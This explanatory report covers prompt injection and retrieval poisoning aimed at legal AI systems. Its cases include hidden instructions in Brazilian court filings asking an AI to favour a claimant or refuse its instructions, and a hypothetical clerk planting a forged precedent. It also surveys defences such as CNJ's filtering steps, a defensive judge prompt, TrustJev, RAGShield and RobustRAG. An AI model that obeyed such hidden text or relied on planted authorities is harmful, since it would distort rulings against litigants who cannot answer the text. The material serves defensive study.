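It is unclear whose AI system the lawyers wanted to influence. The ruling treated the text as an attack on the court's system. But defendants are the ones who contest petitions and challenge their documents, so the wording fits an opposing lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft a reply. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) reports that the lawyers publicly defended themselves by saying they had wanted to protect their client from AI, an explanation compatible with either target. OAB/MT, the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's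 bar association, described harm to both the opposing party and the court.

The wording suggests that the opponent's AI tool was a more likely target than the court's, though a single sentence is limited evidence of intent. The text was unlikely to achieve much against either. The defendant never replied to the petition, so there was no defence for a chatbot to weaken. A court's assistant would not be writing a defence, but an instruction not to challenge documents might have made its summary less critical of them.

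A court can scan the filings that enter its own system for hidden text, but it doesn't control the software a defendant's lawyer uses. If hidden text causes that software to weaken the defence, the court receives a document that looks like poor lawyering, and its own tools will find nothing wrong with the reply.

### Fines at the Supreme Federal Court

Brazil's highest court dealt with its first detected case that September. The hidden text was more than 400 words long, appeared twice in one filing and consisted mostly of argument. Macia (2026) reports in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* that the text set out the strongest reasons for allowing an appeal and suggested the result. The lawyer represented a public servant who had lost her post in a dispute over racial quotas. He admitted responsibility, said that his client had not known, and said he had acted out of distress that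 lower courts had not examined his argument.

Most of those 400 words might have been ordinary advocacy if they had appeared in black type. Because they were hidden, they could reach an AI system without giving the other side a chance to answer, which is what Judge Spader objected to. They also repeated one side's account of the legal issues, so they might have affected retrieval if software had built a search query from the filing.

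Justices Cristiano Zanin and Alexandre de Moraes voted on September 25 to fine the lawyer R$3,242. The court's technology department had built a tool to spot malicious interference and used it to alert Zanin's office, according to Agência Brasil's *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (2026). Zanin said he doesn't use AI in his analyses.

Five days later Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000, who represented a defendant prosecuted over the attack on government buildings on January 8, 2023. His filing contained a short hidden instruction to refuse GPT's commands. Pontes (2026), in *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, reports that the court's technical staff classed it as a possible attempt to bypass security or override official instructions. It contained no request in the client's favour, and a tool that followed it might simply have stopped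 working.

The lawyer said he had received the finished document from a colleague and only filed it. He has appealed, according to RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026). The signature on a filing establishes who is responsible for it, but not who typed the hidden text or whether the signer knew about it.

### Counting only the attempts that failed

Brazilian courts had identified 83 cases by the start of November 2026, according to a count by the television programme *Fantástico* that RedeTV! reported. Ten days later, *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported at least 40 affected filings at the Superior Court of Justice alone. The first figure counts cases and the second counts filings, and the two probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

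These figures cover only attempts that someone caught, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed or whether any of those changed a decision. How people found the known cases isn't very reassuring either. In São Paulo, the text sat in a petition from 2025 until the court found it in 2026, using its own AI tools. Tavares reports that the text contained a request for an AI system to grant the claimant free legal process and any urgent relief, and to summon the defendant.

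The São Paulo text matches, word for word, an example that CIJMG published on May 5, two weeks before the judge in that case demanded an explanation. The centre may have known about the case, or the same sentence may have been circulating among lawyers. If lawyers are copying it from one another, searching old filings for known wordings could be an easy way to find more cases.

In another case, a bank's lawyers found hidden text throughout a 20-page appeal, with instructions to write summaries that always favoured the claimant. A judge in Minas Gerais fined the lawyer responsible R$8,100. An opponent with money and a good law firm can search for such text, but the tenant in the deposit dispute may not know to look for it.

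### What Brazil's judicial council recommended

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most Brazilian courts, approved a set of recommendations on June 9, 2026. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) distinguishes the risk that a system may disclose something it should keep secret from the risk that someone may manipulate its behaviour. An output filter can block passwords and other forbidden content, but a summary distorted by a hidden instruction can still look impartial.

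For this reason the recommended protection begins before the model reads anything. CNJ advises courts to treat all text from filings as untrusted data and to process it in the following way:

1. Extract the text with its visual details, such as size, colour, contrast, layer and position on the page.
2. Separate the text that a reader would normally see from anything hidden or odd.
3. Give the model mainly the visible text, with a record of the document and page it came from.
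4. Keep the suspicious text, log the reason for separating it, and let a person review it.
5. Record the discovery in the case file, so that the judge and the parties know about it.

The last two steps are better than silently deleting hidden text, which would protect the court's tool but leave the other side unaware of the attempt. The other side's own software might also still read the original file. The CNJ leaves any punishment to the judge.

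A searchable scan normally contains an invisible layer of machine-recognised text behind the page image, so a detector that flags every hidden text layer would flag many legitimate documents. An attacker could alter that layer so that it differs from the image. Running text recognition on the image again and comparing the result with the layer would expose many such changes, though recognition errors would cause some false alarms.

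CNJ also wants AI outputs to have fixed formats. A summary should list the main facts, requests, legal grounds, important documents, disputed points and uncertainties, preferably with page references. A tool that only summarises should trigger a block or a warning if it produces the language of a judgment, such as an order granting a request. The list of disputed points could also help against selective framing because it prompts the system to look for the other side's account, although it can't supply a fact that neither side has mentioned.

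To address poisoned databases, the council recommends testing systems with malicious texts planted in their retrieval collections, checking where those collections come from and whether they are current and intact, and covering contamination in incident response plans. But it sorts its measures into three levels of maturity. Separating suspicious text in filings belongs to the middle level, and validating retrieval databases belongs to the advanced one. A court could complete the first two levels, which include identifying data sources, without validating the precedents its system retrieves. That order makes some sense, since courts have found dozens of hidden instructions but no proven case of a deliberately planted precedent, though it also makes them less likely to discover planted precedents.

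CIJMG's earlier, simpler advice distinguished negligent use of AI, such as filing hallucinated citations, from hidden instructions, which it regarded as inherently deliberate. Either could justify a penalty for bad-faith litigation, but hidden instructions could also lead to a fine for offending the dignity of justice and a referral to prosecutors.

It also suggested a defensive prompt for judges. The prompt tells the AI system to ignore instructions from the parties and report any it finds, which seems sensible as an extra precaution. It then tells the system to draft a chapter condemning the party who inserted the text and imposing the maximum fine. This conflicts with CIJMG's own advice that judges should never let AI weigh facts or decide the merits, and should warn a party before imposing that fine. The prompt also assumes that the party inserted the text, which a model can't establish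 by reading the document.

### TrustJev's limit on evidence

A defensive prompt is only text, and other text in the model's input can weaken its effect. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the separation into the model's calculations. It starts from a type of model that chooses among options supplied by an application and doesn't write text. Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, works this way. A model that can only answer "approve" or "manual review" can't invent a third action, but an instruction in a customer's email may still push it towards the wrong answer.

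In one example, a company allows refunds of up to $5 and sends larger requests for manual review. The policy sets the limit, and the customer's email supplies the amount. The decision should change if the amount in the email changes from $200 to $3, but not if the customer adds an instruction to skip the checks.

TrustJev first scores each option using only the policy and the list of options. The calculation blocks every path by which the email could influence this score. The same trusted material also sets a budget β, the most that evidence may add to or subtract from any option's score. The final score of option k is

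z_k = a_k + β × tanh(e_k − ē)

where a_k is the policy score, e_k is the score from the evidence, and ē is the average evidence score over all options. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so evidence can change the gap between two options by at most 2β. If the policy's favourite leads by more than that, no email can overturn it. With policy scores of 5 and 0 and a budget of 2, for example, the most hostile evidence possible still leaves the favourite ahead by 3 to 2.

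Training uses pairs of inputs to teach the model when evidence should affect its answer. In some pairs, an added instruction leaves the correct answer unchanged, while in others a changed fact or policy alters it. The training data also includes the same overriding text in both the policy, where it should affect the answer, and the evidence, where it shouldn't.

Under the threat model, the attacker may know the policy and the options and can write anything in the evidence, but can't change the policy, the options, the model or the boundary between policy and evidence. An attack succeeds if it causes a wrong choice without changing the relevant facts.

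Xu and colleagues built TrustJev on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and compared it with 14 alternatives on three sets of tasks. They averaged accuracy on clean and attacked inputs in a way that penalises weakness on either. TrustJev scored between 90.1% and 99.5%, beating the best alternative on each set by 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points. The researchers acknowledge that leads this small are uncertain with three training runs.

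TrustJev's lead over the strongest alternative was much larger when an attacker had many attempts. On the researchers' own benchmark of authorisation rules, TrustJev resisted all 32 attacks in a fixed pool for 95.77% of the source cases, compared with 80.98% for the alternative. With a single attempt, the gap was only 2.18 points. Small differences add up over repeated attacks. A system that resisted each attack 99% of the time would resist all 32 only 72% of the time if the attacks were independent. This is relevant to courts, where one party may file dozens of documents.

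In a test on alerts from real industrial systems, using attacks that the researchers wrote, TrustJev classified 97.65% of the attacked alerts correctly and Jev 92.56%. Jev wrongly downgraded 16.53% of the serious alerts, compared with 2.35% for TrustJev. But TrustJev wrongly upgraded 2.36% of the ordinary alerts, while Jev upgraded none, so the better choice could depend on which mistake does more harm.

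The mathematical guarantee applied to every test input where the policy alone settled the answer, but to none where the answer depended on facts, because the evidence had to be able to change the result. TrustJev was still more than 99% accurate under attack on the inputs that depended on facts, but that accuracy came from training and was not guaranteed. The deposit dispute depends on facts, as do most cases that reach a tribunal.

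Xu and colleagues also tested only fixed attacks, so an attacker who adjusts the text after seeing the model's responses might do better. Their benchmark contains few cases with ambiguous policies or incomplete evidence, both common in litigation. The tested version reads at most 1,536 tokens, roughly two or three pages, and a lease alone can be longer.

The threat model excludes selective framing. TrustJev treats changed facts as legitimate input and cannot detect which facts a party left out or made up. If the landlord mentions the wardrobe but omits the four years, the system is supposed to respond to the facts as given.

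A tribunal would also have to decide whether to treat its retrieved precedents as evidence or as policy. If it treats them as evidence, TrustJev's training would push the model to disregard any new rule they contain, even a genuine one. If it treats them as policy, a forged precedent would help set both the policy scores and the budget, and could give one side a lead too large for true facts in the case file to overturn.

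## Checking where an authority came from

A tribunal can trust retrieved precedents only if somebody checked them before the system could retrieve them. Checking is easier in law than on the open web because a genuine decision has a court, a date, a docket number and an official copy. A clerk can often use these to expose a false decision without judging its reasoning.

Few researchers have focused on checking where retrieved material came from. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts 64 papers mainly about attacks, including 42 about attacks on the stored knowledge. It counts only four mainly about protecting that knowledge at the source or tracing bad answers back to it.

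### Admission and signatures

In the deposit dispute, the clerk can plant a forged decision because one person can both write a text and store it. The tribunal could divide the work between two people. The clerk would propose adding a decision, and a colleague would look up its docket number in the tribunal's case records and take the text from there rather than from the clerk. The system would then store a hash of the text so that any later change could be detected.

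Texts from other institutions need a different proof, such as a digital signature. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder signed exactly this file. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which puts federal laws and regulations online, already does this. Its policy requires it to use checksums, a kind of hash, and to sign its PDF files. According to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*, a signature verifies who signed a document and that nobody has altered it since.

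But the signature applies only to the file, and GPO tells users that it does not cover text they copy out. A RAG system copies text out of every document it indexes, so it has to check each file's signature first and then keep its own record of which checked file each passage came from.

Even that doesn't protect the embeddings, which the retriever uses to rank texts. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) examines knowledge packs, which are bundles of texts and ready-made embeddings for systems that work offline. An attacker with write access can alter the embeddings without changing the signed text. A verifier can recompute the embeddings and compare them with the stored ones, but if it tolerates small differences, the attacker can use that tolerance to change the results for a predictable share of queries. The share depends on how close the competing texts' scores are. If the tolerance lets an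 attacker move each score by 0.01, two texts 0.015 apart can swap places, but the second and third texts in the original deposit search, at 0.94 and 0.80, are too far apart.

The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA) is a model law for American states. It requires a state to authenticate its official electronic legal texts, preserve them and keep them accessible, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The American Association of Law Libraries' table *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Montana's legislature also passed *An Act Adopting the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2025). Most of the 24 jurisdictions in the table cover constitutions, statutes and regulations, but only eight clearly include reported court decisions, so the act covers precedents less widely than its name suggests.

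The Illinois General Assembly's text of the act also requires anyone who disputes an authenticated record to show that it is probably not authentic. That burden of proof is reasonable for ordinary texts, but if an insider altered a rule before the publisher authenticated it, the burden would fall on the person the false rule harmed.

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) reports an experiment in which the signer could not be trusted. The researchers added 150 poisoned passages to a pack of 950 and signed the result with the publisher's current key. Both of their verifiers correctly accepted it. A model with 3 billion parameters had answered all 30 targeted questions correctly from the clean pack, but answered none correctly from the poisoned one. The attack counted as a full success on 14 of the questions. Checking the answers against the retrieved passages reduced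 this only to 13, because the planted passages supported the false answers.

### Looking up each citation

A register lets a tribunal check decisions that carry no signature. In 2024, the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs the free case archive CourtListener, launched a lookup tool with nearly ten million citations (Lissner, 2024, *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*). The collection has since nearly doubled. A user can submit about 50 pages of text, and the software finds the references in it, standardises their abbreviations and looks them up.

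According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the tool may find the reference, fail to find it, fail to recognise the series of law reports, or find several matches. For example, "1 H. 150" matches a case from Ohio and another from Hawaii. When the tool finds a match, it returns the record of the real case, so a program can compare the names and catch an invented one such as "Holliday".

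Comparing case names causes false alarms. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reports that, in a hands-on test, a checker built on CourtListener caught the reviewer's made-up citations but also rejected genuine ones whose names contained abbreviations. The checker gave the same message for some real cases that had only a Westlaw number as it did for the invented ones. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* notes that such opinions are difficult, and sometimes impossible, to get without an expensive subscription.

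A citation missing from the register may still be genuine, because the register may be incomplete. Suppose that 1% of citations are invented and the register lacks 5% of the genuine cases. Out of 1,000 citations, a lookup would fail to find 10 invented cases and about 50 real ones, so only about one in six of the missing citations would be invented. A tribunal that automatically rejected every missing citation would mostly punish people for citing genuine but obscure cases.

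AI checkers can also mistake a genuine citation for a false one when a database lookup fails to find it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and gave five models tools to find them. The test included 129 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 24.0%, partly because it searched elsewhere before deciding.

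GPT-5 found 82.8% of the planted errors, including 84.0% of the misrepresented holdings, which is better than an existence check could do. It found only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free archives often lack the official page numbers. The models tested are now old, but newer ones would also lack those page numbers. Only 47.6% of GPT-5's flags were right. Half of the excerpts had an inserted error, and real briefs probably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of its flags would be false alarms in practice.

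A checker also needs to look up whether a case is still good law. CourtListener doesn't record this, so the checker needs a commercial service such as Westlaw's KeyCite or Lexis's Shepard's. The status information should come from outside the retrieved texts, because attacks like that of Lu and colleagues rely on claims that the true answer is out of date. If the clerk's forgery includes a claim that an appeal court rejected the ruling on scuffed paint, the system should look for the appeal decision before accepting the claim.

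Better public registers would make these checks easier. Canada's free database, CanLII, has generally complete coverage of court judgments since 2001. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that expected people to check AI-supplied cases with "a simple search on CanLII", but an American judge can't reasonably expect the same.

### RAGShield

Patil's RAGShield combines several of these checks in a design for government services. It borrows from software supply chains, where a company verifies who produced a component before building it into a product. The attackers in its threat model range from a member of the public to an insider with valid credentials who knows how the defence works.

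Each new document needs a record of its source, trust level, date, hash and signature. The system removes hidden text before computing the hash, and blocks a document if more than 20% of it was hidden. (The version that Patil built appears to strip only zero-width characters, so white text on a white page might survive.) The retriever then multiplies similarity by trust:

score = similarity × τ^α

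Here τ is the source's trust level, from 0.1 to 1, and α sets how much trust affects the score. With α = 1, a public comment that copies the query perfectly scores only 0.3.

The same formula can rank genuine authorities badly. Suppose the deposit tribunal gives statutes a trust level of 1 and its own decisions 0.8. The ruling on scuffed paint falls from 0.96 to 0.77. The commercial redecoration rule, which doesn't apply, stays at 0.94 and moves into first place, and the rule for homes comes second with 0.80. With k = 2, the model now gets the governing rule but not the precedent that interprets it.

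Signatures can't stop an insider, so three further checks compare each new document with those already stored. The first flags a document whose similarity to an authoritative text lies between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that it covers the same subject but makes a different claim. The second flags a claim if too few other documents resemble it. The third flags a document that is too far from the average for its subject.

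Patil tested the design on 500 passages from Natural Questions with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attacker | No defence | Signatures and hidden-text removal | Comparison with stored texts | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forger of signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
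| Author of hidden text | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who knows the defence | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero success rates are weaker evidence than they appear. The attacks rarely worked even without a defence, whereas PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the comparison checks stopped all of them without signatures. The rates also stayed at zero at every threshold Patil tried. He interprets this as robustness, but it could equally mean that these attacks were easy to spot. Patil also only simulated the signatures and the competing defences.

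Patil also reports no false alarms for the design, but describes no test with genuine documents added later. A real amendment covers the same subject as the old rule and makes a different claim, which is what the first check looks for. Yingyan He similarly concluded that the approved list for building regulations could not tell a poisoned new document from a legitimate new amendment, even though new amendments are what users of such a system most need.

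Patil reports a serious failure in which an insider changed a single number in each of 20 stored documents. The attack succeeded 17.5% of the time because the system checks only new documents. Recording a hash of every stored document would expose these changes. The altered passages had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, which suggests that a new document could also get through if it copied an official text and changed one figure. It would score too high for the first check to flag it, and the second check would count the original as support for it.

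The comparison checks also rely on the stored collection being clean. Attack success rose to 5.7% when 5% of the collection was already poisoned, and to 12.9% when 10% was. A tribunal should therefore audit its old decisions before installing such a system.

The paper's main theorem deserves more doubt than its experiments. It says that if a fraction p of documents have valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge one, then

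attack success ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without the defence

Partial signing may protect much less than the formula implies if the system still admits unsigned texts. PoisonedRAG needed five texts among millions, so an attacker could succeed through a 1% unsigned share almost as easily as through a larger one. If the system rejects every new unsigned text, an attacker who relies on unsigned texts can add nothing, whatever p is.

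### Tracing RAGShield's own citations

The paper's claim about government use shows why confirming that a source exists isn't enough. Patil writes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, documented 89 RAG-based services for citizens across 28 agencies. The cited report, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), exists under the number and title given, but it contains no such figure. GAO selected 12 agencies and counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 of them in 2024. About 61% supported the agencies' internal work and 15% fell under government services. Nearly a third of the 282 uses were still at the earliest stage.

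When introducing services for citizens, Patil also mentions USAi, a federal platform launched in August 2025. The General Services Administration, which runs USAi, describes it as a place for government staff to try out chat, coding and summarising tools.

Another mismatch is in Patil's main compliance claim, which relies on control SA-12 in the fifth revision of a federal catalogue of security controls. Cloudaware's *SA-12 Supply Chain Protection*, a copy of the entry, marks the control as withdrawn and merged into a newer family of controls. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists that family among the revision's most significant changes.

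None of this undermines the experiments, and nothing indicates how the errors arose. But the GAO report and a signed copy of Patil's paper would both pass every origin check. A reader would have to open the report to learn that the figure of 89 services isn't in it.

### How Westlaw and Lexis label false citations

Legal publishers face a related problem when a genuine opinion discusses an invented case. After their brief trouble with *Varghese*, both large services developed a routine for handling such opinions, which UNC Law Library described in June 2026. They leave the false citation in place because it is part of the official record, but they try not to link it to anything, and they put a notice near the top of the page.

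According to Westlaw's notice, a party's or lawyer's AI tools probably generated the unverified citations, which are "not attributable to the Court". Lexis was introducing a shorter notice with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspect citation and see what kind of falsehood it was, such as a fictional quotation from a real case.

By June 5, 2026, Lexis had flagged 889 opinions (673 federal, 216 state or territorial) and Westlaw 797 (645 federal, 152 state or territorial). Charlotin's list had 1,058 American cases at about the same time. His list and the publishers' totals mostly show what courts caught.

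The notices suit human readers better than software. Westlaw's wording would be misleading on an order like the one in *Shahid*, where the trial court itself had relied on invented cases. Splitting an opinion into passages can also separate the notice from the false holding. The wording can change too, and the UNC librarian noticed Westlaw's revision only because an automatic alert for the old phrase had stopped working. A tribunal's system would need the warning as a separate field attached to every passage and, ideally, to the specific citation.

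### Rules for people who file

Courts can also require the filer to do the checking. On May 28, 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's signature rule. Anyone who signs a filing, with or without a law degree, now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer a chance to be heard, a court can sanction a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

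Another part of the rule, which requires good grounds for a document, covers only what the signer knows or believes. The new part isn't limited in this way, so a lawyer who honestly trusted a chatbot's invented citation has still made a false representation. The rule doesn't mention AI, and an accompanying order stops Florida's courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. This seems sensible, because an invented case does the same damage whether a person or an AI invented it. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case with a misstated holding.

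New York's AI-specific rule requires people who plan to use AI to understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their filings (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). Texas has proposed wording that expressly covers quotations and holdings as well as citations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). That wording would cover more of the errors that people miss when they check only whether an authority exists.

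There is little evidence that AI disclosure rules reduce false citations. National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that they don't, citing more than 1,500 American incidents in three years, over 650 of them from the first months of 2026. Rule 11, which governs filings in federal civil cases, already required lawyers to certify that existing law supported their claims. The article plausibly suggests that lawyers who ignore that duty may ignore a disclosure form too. Rodriguez's *Harboring No Hallucinations* (2026) proposes amending Rule 11.

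Neither a rising total nor the drop in Charlotin's quarterly counts during 2026 proves whether the rules worked. The total might have risen faster without them, and better models are one possible cause of the drop, although Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement up to late 2025. In their tests, the rate of false citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document. A proper test would compare false citations in random samples of filings from Florida and from states without such a rule, before and after Florida's rule took effect on June 15, 2026. Counting court decisions would not be a reliable test because a new rule may also make judges look harder for false citations.

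The National Law Review article proposes that lawyers attach a copy of every case they cite and that filing software reject any citation without one, on the grounds that nobody can produce a copy of a case that doesn't exist. But Mata's lawyers produced the text of *Varghese*, a case that doesn't exist, so the software would also have to compare each copy with an official source. A separate National Law Review article suggests requiring each citation to link to an authoritative source, which avoids that weakness where such a source exists.

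### Removing a false text and finding its effects

If a false authority gets past the checks, deleting it isn't enough. The system may also hold the same claim in embeddings, summaries or, as in the building-regulations study, descriptions in a graph, and past decisions may have relied on it.

To find them, a tribunal needs a log of every text that the model received for each draft, including those it did not cite. The log can be small. Patil estimates about one kilobyte per query. If A₀ is the set of decisions whose drafts drew on the false text, the search continues outward:

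Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ plus every decision that cites or drew on a decision in Aₙ

The search stops when a round finds no new decisions. If three deposit decisions used the clerk's forgery and four later ones relied on those three, someone has to review all seven. Some may be right for other reasons, so an order shouldn't be reversed just because it is on the list.

Without a log, investigators have to reconstruct which passages led to an answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes two methods for doing this once someone suspects an answer. RAGForensics traces a bad output to the passages responsible, and *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each passage's responsibility based on its retrieval and its effect on the answer.

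Patil counts tracing as part of the defence, using the formula

P(defence) = D + (1 − D) × P(forensic)

where D is the chance of catching an insider's document on arrival and P(forensic) is the chance of identifying the source later. If D is 60% and P(forensic) is 90%, the result is 96%. Yet 40% of the attacks would have reached the database, and a tenant who lost €900 to one of them needs a new decision as well as an explanation.

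### Genuine orders and private records

The trial court's order in *Shahid* came from a real court and concerned a real case, so it would have passed checks of its signature, docket and register entry. Only the citations inside the order revealed the problem. To catch such an order, a tribunal would have to look up every citation in a decision before storing it. Later decisions may cite only the order, so any warning about the order has to be added to each of them as well, which again requires the log. Origin checks also can't show whether a genuine rule applies to the dispute, which the applicability check has to determine.

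Outside public law, there may be no independent record to check an authority against. A company's refund policy or a landlords' association's code may exist only in its owner's database. The past decisions that an AI agent records and consults as precedents usually have no outside register either. Yingyan He cites work by Fei and colleagues on agents whose memories form a graph. With such agents, a defence that checks only where the retrieved records came from can miss an untrusted change to the links between them, even though that change determines which records the agent sees.

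An organisation can build its own register of rules, with two people approving each new rule and a permanent history of changes. An insider who controls both the register and the database could still alter them together. Sending a daily hash of the whole collection to an outside auditor would make such changes detectable. The auditor could prove that a rule matches the one the organisation stored on a given date, but not that the organisation had properly adopted it.

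## Limiting what a few planted texts can do

An insider may get a false decision past every check on its origin. Some defences are therefore designed to stop planted texts from changing the answer even when the retriever returns a few of them. The simplest is a vote. Suppose the deposit tribunal's system retrieves ten past cases, seven won by tenants and three by landlords, and follows the majority.

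If the clerk plants a case that a landlord won, and it pushes out one that a tenant won, the count becomes 6–4 for the tenant. A second planted case produces a 5–5 tie, and a third reverses the result to 4–6. Each planted case shifts the margin by two, because the tenant loses a vote and the landlord gains one.

### How much a vote can withstand

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this arithmetic into a theorem. They studied nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new item by a vote among the most similar stored ones. The largest number of poisoned items that can never change the result is

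e = ⌈(a − b + t) / 2⌉ − 1

where a and b are the votes for the leading side and the runner-up, ⌈…⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if ties go to the leading side and 0 if they don't. For a 7–3 vote, e is 1, or 2 if the tribunal resolves ties for the tenant.

The guarantee holds however cleverly the attacker words the planted case, and it also covers altered and deleted cases. It applies even to a vote that may already be poisoned. If the tribunal sees a 7–3 vote and at most one case in the database is false, the vote would have come out the same way without the false case. A system could therefore print the margin beside each draft. But five planted cases could turn even a unanimous vote of ten into a tie, and PoisonedRAG's attacker plants five texts per question.

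Jia and colleagues tested the method on images, where a vote can include far more than ten neighbours. With 1,000 poisoned examples among the training images of handwritten digits, one version of the method guaranteed more correct answers than two leading alternatives. The alternatives train many models that vote, each on a different part of the data, so one bad example can spoil several votes instead of one.

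A result that a method fails to certify may still be safe. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that earlier methods could confirm that some results were robust but left the other cases undecided. Their method can also find the changes that overturn a result.

### RobustRAG: one answer per text

A vote is easy to count when the only answers are "repay" and "keep". Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, extended the idea to answers in free text, where "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. Their defence, RobustRAG, works as follows:

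1. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved text.
2. The system drops every answer of "I don't know".
3. Software lists the distinct keywords in each remaining answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
4. The system keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
5. The model answers the question again from those keywords alone, without the texts.

For short answers, the threshold is 0.2 × n or 3, whichever is lower, where n is the number of answers left after step 2. With ten answers, it is 2. A single planted text affects only one answer, so the system drops any word that only the planted text supports. If a word appears in just one genuine answer, the attacker can still make the system keep it by repeating it in the planted text.

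A program can therefore check every attack at once. It takes the genuine texts, lists the words that an attacker could rescue, and generates the final answer for every combination of those words. If all the answers are correct, the question is certified. The program skips questions with more than 15 such words and counts them as uncertified. The certificate covers an attacker who knows the model, the database, the question and the defence itself, as long as the attacker controls no more than the assumed number of texts.

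A second version of RobustRAG combines the answers word by word. The model predicts the next word from each text separately, and the system adds up the probabilities for each candidate word. No probability can exceed 1, so each planted text can add at most 1 to a word's total.

The tests used 100 questions per set, ten web pages per question and one planted page. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, in percentages of questions:

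| Method | RealtimeQA: correct without an attack | RealtimeQA: certified correct | Natural Questions: correct without an attack | Natural Questions: certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61 | – | 57 | – |
| Keywords | 64 | 34 | 56 | 31 |
| Word by word | 61 | 31 | 53 | 36 |

RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly here. The largest drop on these short-answer questions was seven points, with a different model. On multiple-choice questions, where a plain majority vote is enough, the certified share rose to between 69% and 71%. A tribunal choosing between "repay" and "keep" is closer to the multiple-choice case, although it would still need to write reasons.

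RobustRAG did better against two real attacks than its certificates guaranteed. It reduced the attacks' success rate on the short-answer questions from 37–97% to 3–15%.

The certified share is measured on test questions whose correct answers the researchers already knew. If 34% of them are certified, a tribunal still can't tell whether its next dispute would be. Certification also becomes impossible when half the texts are false. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person relying only on the retrieved texts couldn't answer reliably unless the useful genuine ones outnumbered the planted ones.

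Reading texts one at a time causes a further problem in law, because the answer often depends on two texts together. The rule for homes requires the landlord to return the deposit by a deadline, and another decision explains which damage the landlord may deduct for. A model might order full repayment if it reads only the first, or fail to mention the deadline if it reads only the second. RobustRAG can put neighbouring texts into groups of two or three, but then one planted text spoils a whole group. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single text can answer.

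An attacker could also plant passages that are harmless alone and mislead a model only when it reads them with genuine evidence. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tests such passages and saves four matched answers per question to count both the errors a defence prevents and those it introduces.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full texts for the final answer, which helps with longer answers. The model first answers from each text separately, as in RobustRAG. A smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest group of texts whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that group to the answering model. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked texts.

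With 20 texts, there are about a million possible groups, which a computer can check in milliseconds. Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen group very likely contains no planted text if at most a fifth of the texts are planted, the contradiction checker rarely errs, and there are many texts. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half the texts are planted.

The test used ten retrieved texts, one of which contained a planted instruction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions.

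| Method | No attack | Highest-ranked text planted | Lowest-ranked text planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

For larger sets, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two texts each and compares the answers they produce. In the draw, each text has 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it. The lowest-ranked of 50 texts has about a 2% chance of appearing in at least one of the samples, so planting it has almost no effect. When the highest-ranked text was planted, accuracy fell from 68.6% to 60.8% for GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions and from 72% to 54% for Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA.

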